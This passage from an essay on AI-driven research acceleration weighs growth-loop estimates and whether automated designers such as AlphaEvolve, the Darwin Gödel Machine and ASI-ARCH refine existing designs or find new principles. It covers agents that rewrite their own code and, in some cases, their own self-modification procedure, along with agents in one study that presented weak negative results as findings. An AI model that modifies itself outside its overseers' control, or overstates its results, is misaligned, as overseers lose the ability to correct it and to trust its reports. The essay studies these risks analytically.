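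To estimate the real effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If the engineers' later estimate of a fourfold gain is right, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, it would have risen more than ninefold. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although they think it is getting stronger.

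The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests, because figures from their own paper can support either answer. In one of the estimates they list, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But they also say that a fourfold gain for engineers is probably an overestimate, and that labour is only part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

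Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues also think the gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few data sets and several of the same people appear throughout this research. Whitfill, for example, co-wrote the work on *r*, the work on elasticity and the calibration.

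Even a real acceleration could be short. Suppose that training a system involves two processes, each using half the compute, and that machines are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduced that one's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such short accelerations "growth spurts". They think AI will help most where checking whether a change has worked takes few resources, so progress might be fast in those parts of the work and then be held back by the others.

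### Experiments that would give better answers

To measure the returns to research, someone could give AI agents a fixed amount of compute, ask them to make a training method more efficient, and record how much work each doubling of efficiency takes. If the total work done so far grows less than twofold from one doubling to the next, *r* is above 1. The NanoGPT contest is a small version of this test, though its results might not apply to larger systems. Ho and Whitfill would also test how much past progress came from better training data and how much from better algorithms. They would think an explosion less likely if most of that progress came from data.

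Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how well labour and compute substitute for each other by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing what they achieve. They admit that this would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour, however, would be too small a change to show whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. In the table of elasticities above, twice the labour multiplies research by 1.33 if they are complements and by 1.46 if they are substitutes, a difference that a trial with a few dozen teams could easily miss. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 2 and 266. A company could not hire enough people for such a trial, but it could run enough AI agents. It would have to count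 the compute the agents used for thinking separately from the compute they used for experiments.

The company would then have to check whether the ideas that did best in small experiments also worked in its largest systems. As Ho and Whitfill point out, this check takes as much compute as training one of those systems, so very few organisations could do it.

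## Evidence on whether automated designers refine existing designs or find new ones

How far machines can get with a fixed stock of chips depends partly on the kind of improvement they find. Good declined to guess what principles later machines would devise. But AI systems now design parts of other AI systems and of the chips they run on, so we can look at what they have changed.

### A working test

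A change is a refinement if a short description of how the earlier design works, leaving out its sizes, settings and exact code, still fits the later design. If only the size has changed, the change is instead an enlargement. If the description no longer fits, the later design works on a new principle.

For example, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Doubling its units doesn't change this. The Transformer, which people designed in 2017, lets each word draw directly on other words instead of passing a memory along. The description of an LSTM doesn't fit this design, so the Transformer used a new principle.

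Whether an automated designer has refined an existing design or found a new one can depend on how detailed the description is. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) presents a borderline case, Context-First DeltaNet, which came out of an automated search. The earlier design it builds on stores what it has read in a grid of numbers and corrects the grid when its predictions are wrong. Context-First DeltaNet adds a simpler memory, which supplies the same information whatever the network is looking up. The network corrects this memory first and then uses the grid to fit the remaining error. Described broadly, both designs carry a memory forward and correct it after each error. A more detailed description would distinguish them, because the earlier design has only one memory. I would call this a refinement, though someone who works on memory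 in neural networks might reasonably disagree.

### Searching among parts that people chose

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to write descriptions of others, using the accuracy of the resulting networks as its reward. The search used 800 graphics chips for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). On a standard image test, the best design had an error rate of 3.65 percent, 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best model of a similar kind. On a language test, the search produced a recurrent cell, the unit that carries memory from word to word, that outperformed the LSTM cell. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the search could generate convolutional layers, connections that skip or branch, and recurrent cells. It could arrange these in ways nobody had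 tried, but only within a range that people had set. The new cell was still recurrent, whereas the Transformer, which people designed in 2017, has no recurrent cell.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that can change almost any part of a program. The user supplies a problem statement, a starting program, and usually an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the better programs found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

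Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a small program for a heavily used calculation, in the training of its Gemini models. The system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5 percent of training time, so eliminating its running time entirely could not have saved much more than that. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it had slightly sped up the training of its own successors, but the kernel still performed the same calculation.

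AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI processors. The new circuit had to pass checks that it did the same job as the old one, which leaves little room for a new principle. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its next processors. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called one of the circuits "counterintuitive". A surprising circuit can still be a refinement, just as a chess master's routine idea can look imaginative to an amateur.

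AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. The saving over Strassen's method grows with larger matrices, because a program can split them into blocks and apply the new method repeatedly. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the saving is about 10 percent. By the working test this is a refinement, because both methods reduce the number of multiplications by combining entries. But improving on Strassen's method in this setting took 56 years, so a refinement can be very hard to find.

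A search program rewritten by AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to how the program started, learned and scored its progress. This resembles Good's idea of a machine that designs a better designer, although the rewritten program could do only one job.

People still had to decide what counted as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

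### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical machine that would rewrite its own program only after proving, without running experiments, that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice, so they replaced the proof with a test.

The system is a coding agent that edits its own code. Its language model stays fixed, and the agent changes only the program around the model, which gives it tools and organises its work. The original agent could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier agent, which studied records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version joined an archive if it could still edit code.

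The best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best attempt. These changes are refinements, since the best agent is still a fixed model using tools in a loop.

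Refinements of this kind can greatly improve performance. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks. The best agent solved 59.5 percent with the same model.

The experiment also tested whether better designers produce better designs, as Good's argument assumes. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes to later agents. They improved in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system, in which improved agents made the changes, did better. This supports Good's assumption, at least for coding agents over 80 rounds. Designing a coding agent is itself a coding task, so the agents were improving the skill they needed for the next design.

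Even in the full system, the agents could not change the rules for choosing which earlier agent to build on, or retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues say that retraining would take a lot of computing power, and they leave it to future work. Some other systems can change more of themselves. The earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). That is close to what Good called learning of type II. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

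### ASI-ARCH and the claim of new architectures

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, set out to go beyond refining existing designs. Their system, ASI-ARCH, writes the code for new neural network designs instead of choosing from a list of parts. They applied it to linear attention, in which doubling the length of a text doubles the work of relating its words to one another, instead of roughly quadrupling it as in a standard Transformer.

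ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on small networks with 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and 1,350 of its designs did better than an existing one called DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, still far smaller than leading models. The best averaged 52.01 percent over 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human design.

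An earlier version of the paper called this a demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research, a phrase the current abstract does not use. Critics suspected that the system had produced many similar designs and that the winners were lucky. Luck alone is unlikely to explain why three-quarters of the designs beat DeltaNet in the small experiments. But the best design's scores suggest some luck or overfitting. It beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight tests that guided the search, but by only 0.25 points on six new ones.

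The five finalists also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40 percent more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every design on the same amount of text, but in the time the finalists took, DeltaNet could have processed about 20 to 50 percent more, which might have closed a gap of one point.

By the working test, the finalists are refinements. They keep DeltaNet's way of updating its memory and add further paths for information, with gates that control how much passes through each. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to classify where the ideas came from:

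| Source of the ideas | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human research papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% |

These percentages depend on which ideas one model labelled original, but they suggest that the best designs relied less on original ideas than the rest did, even though the scoring rewarded novelty. A third of each design's score was a language model's rating, based partly on how much the design differed from DeltaNet.

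Other rules worked against large departures. The system stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as DeltaNet's. It also discarded any design whose training error was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network had access to the answers. This precaution is sensible because such a result would usually be a mistake, but it would also have discarded a real breakthrough of that size.

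A later system, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), searched for training methods and ways of preparing data as well as architectures. Its architecture search again started from about 100 papers by human researchers. The best model it found improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did.

As of June 2026, no AI-designed architecture had replaced the Transformer in leading models. Anthropic wrote that month that all current frontier models used it. Google has said that it uses AlphaEvolve's faster kernel to train Gemini, and companies may have adopted other smaller AI-designed changes without announcing them.

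### Fixed goals and open questions

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

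Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the result does not mean real training would go 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very rapid progress at refinement. It provides little evidence about whether models can find new principles, because the task is to make existing code faster without breaking it.

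In another project, Anthropic's agents had more freedom. They had to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

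In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without giving them a score to optimize. They gave the agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. They had to write a paper on each question, and the researchers behind the original papers graded the results.

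The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers did better on originality, where one scored 3 out of 4 and the other 2. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.

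Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the researchers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question using their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are among the authors, are also known critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Still, the failures are specific, and they suggest that finding a new principle requires having an idea, testing it properly, and continuing to work on it when the first results are poor. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed something similar on a smaller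 scale. The line of agents that led to its best design included two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a variant of the system that always built on the latest version performed worse.

None of these systems is an ultraintelligent machine. People invented the Transformer, so a machine that far surpasses them at every intellectual activity should be at least as good at inventing something comparable, provided there is something left to find. That present systems have not done so is therefore weak evidence about Good's machines. The tasks also favour refinement, because a program can easily check whether code runs faster or a test score rises. Scoring an unfamiliar design is much harder, since it may need months of work before it beats the old one.

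### Where past improvements came from

The history of human research gives some idea of how much a machine would miss if it could only refine existing designs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and asked which changes were responsible.

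Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, such as a better way of marking the positions of words. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain from all the changes tested, including the move from the LSTM, was only about a third of the product of the separate gains.

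The move from the LSTM to the Transformer was different because its benefit grew with the amount of training. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute in use by 2023 gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The table divides this gain into doublings and shows how the working test applies to each part.

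| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | By the working test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | New principle |
| A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | Refinement |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 1.4 | Mostly refinement |
| Together | 3,360 times | 11.7 | |

One new principle therefore accounts for more than 70 percent of the doublings. The other changes include mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each word. Anthropic counts these among the field's rare breakthroughs, but they are borderline by the working test, since the rest of the network can still be an ordinary Transformer. Without the Transformer, eleven years of improvements amount to less than a tenfold gain.

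The calculation rests on a large extrapolation, because the biggest network in these scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. Its result of 3,360 times is also well below the 22,000 times that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, although another researcher has argued that the larger figure may be about ten times too high. The result also depends on using the LSTM as the baseline, since a calculation that started from the Transformer would include only the much smaller gains that came afterwards.

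Anthropic draws a more optimistic conclusion from a similar view of the history. It says that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind its models now do well. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up research between breakthroughs. But if Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the few breakthroughs matter disproportionately, and machines that could only refine existing designs would soon depend on people for the next breakthrough.

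The figures also make it harder to separate the effect of new principles from the effect of scale. Over roughly the same decade, the compute used to train language models grew about ten-million-fold, far more than the gain from algorithms. Much of the Transformer's value came from that growth, because its advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold in small experiments and, by extrapolation, several hundredfold in large ones. Machines that could improve only their software might discover an equally good principle but lack the chips to get most of its benefit.
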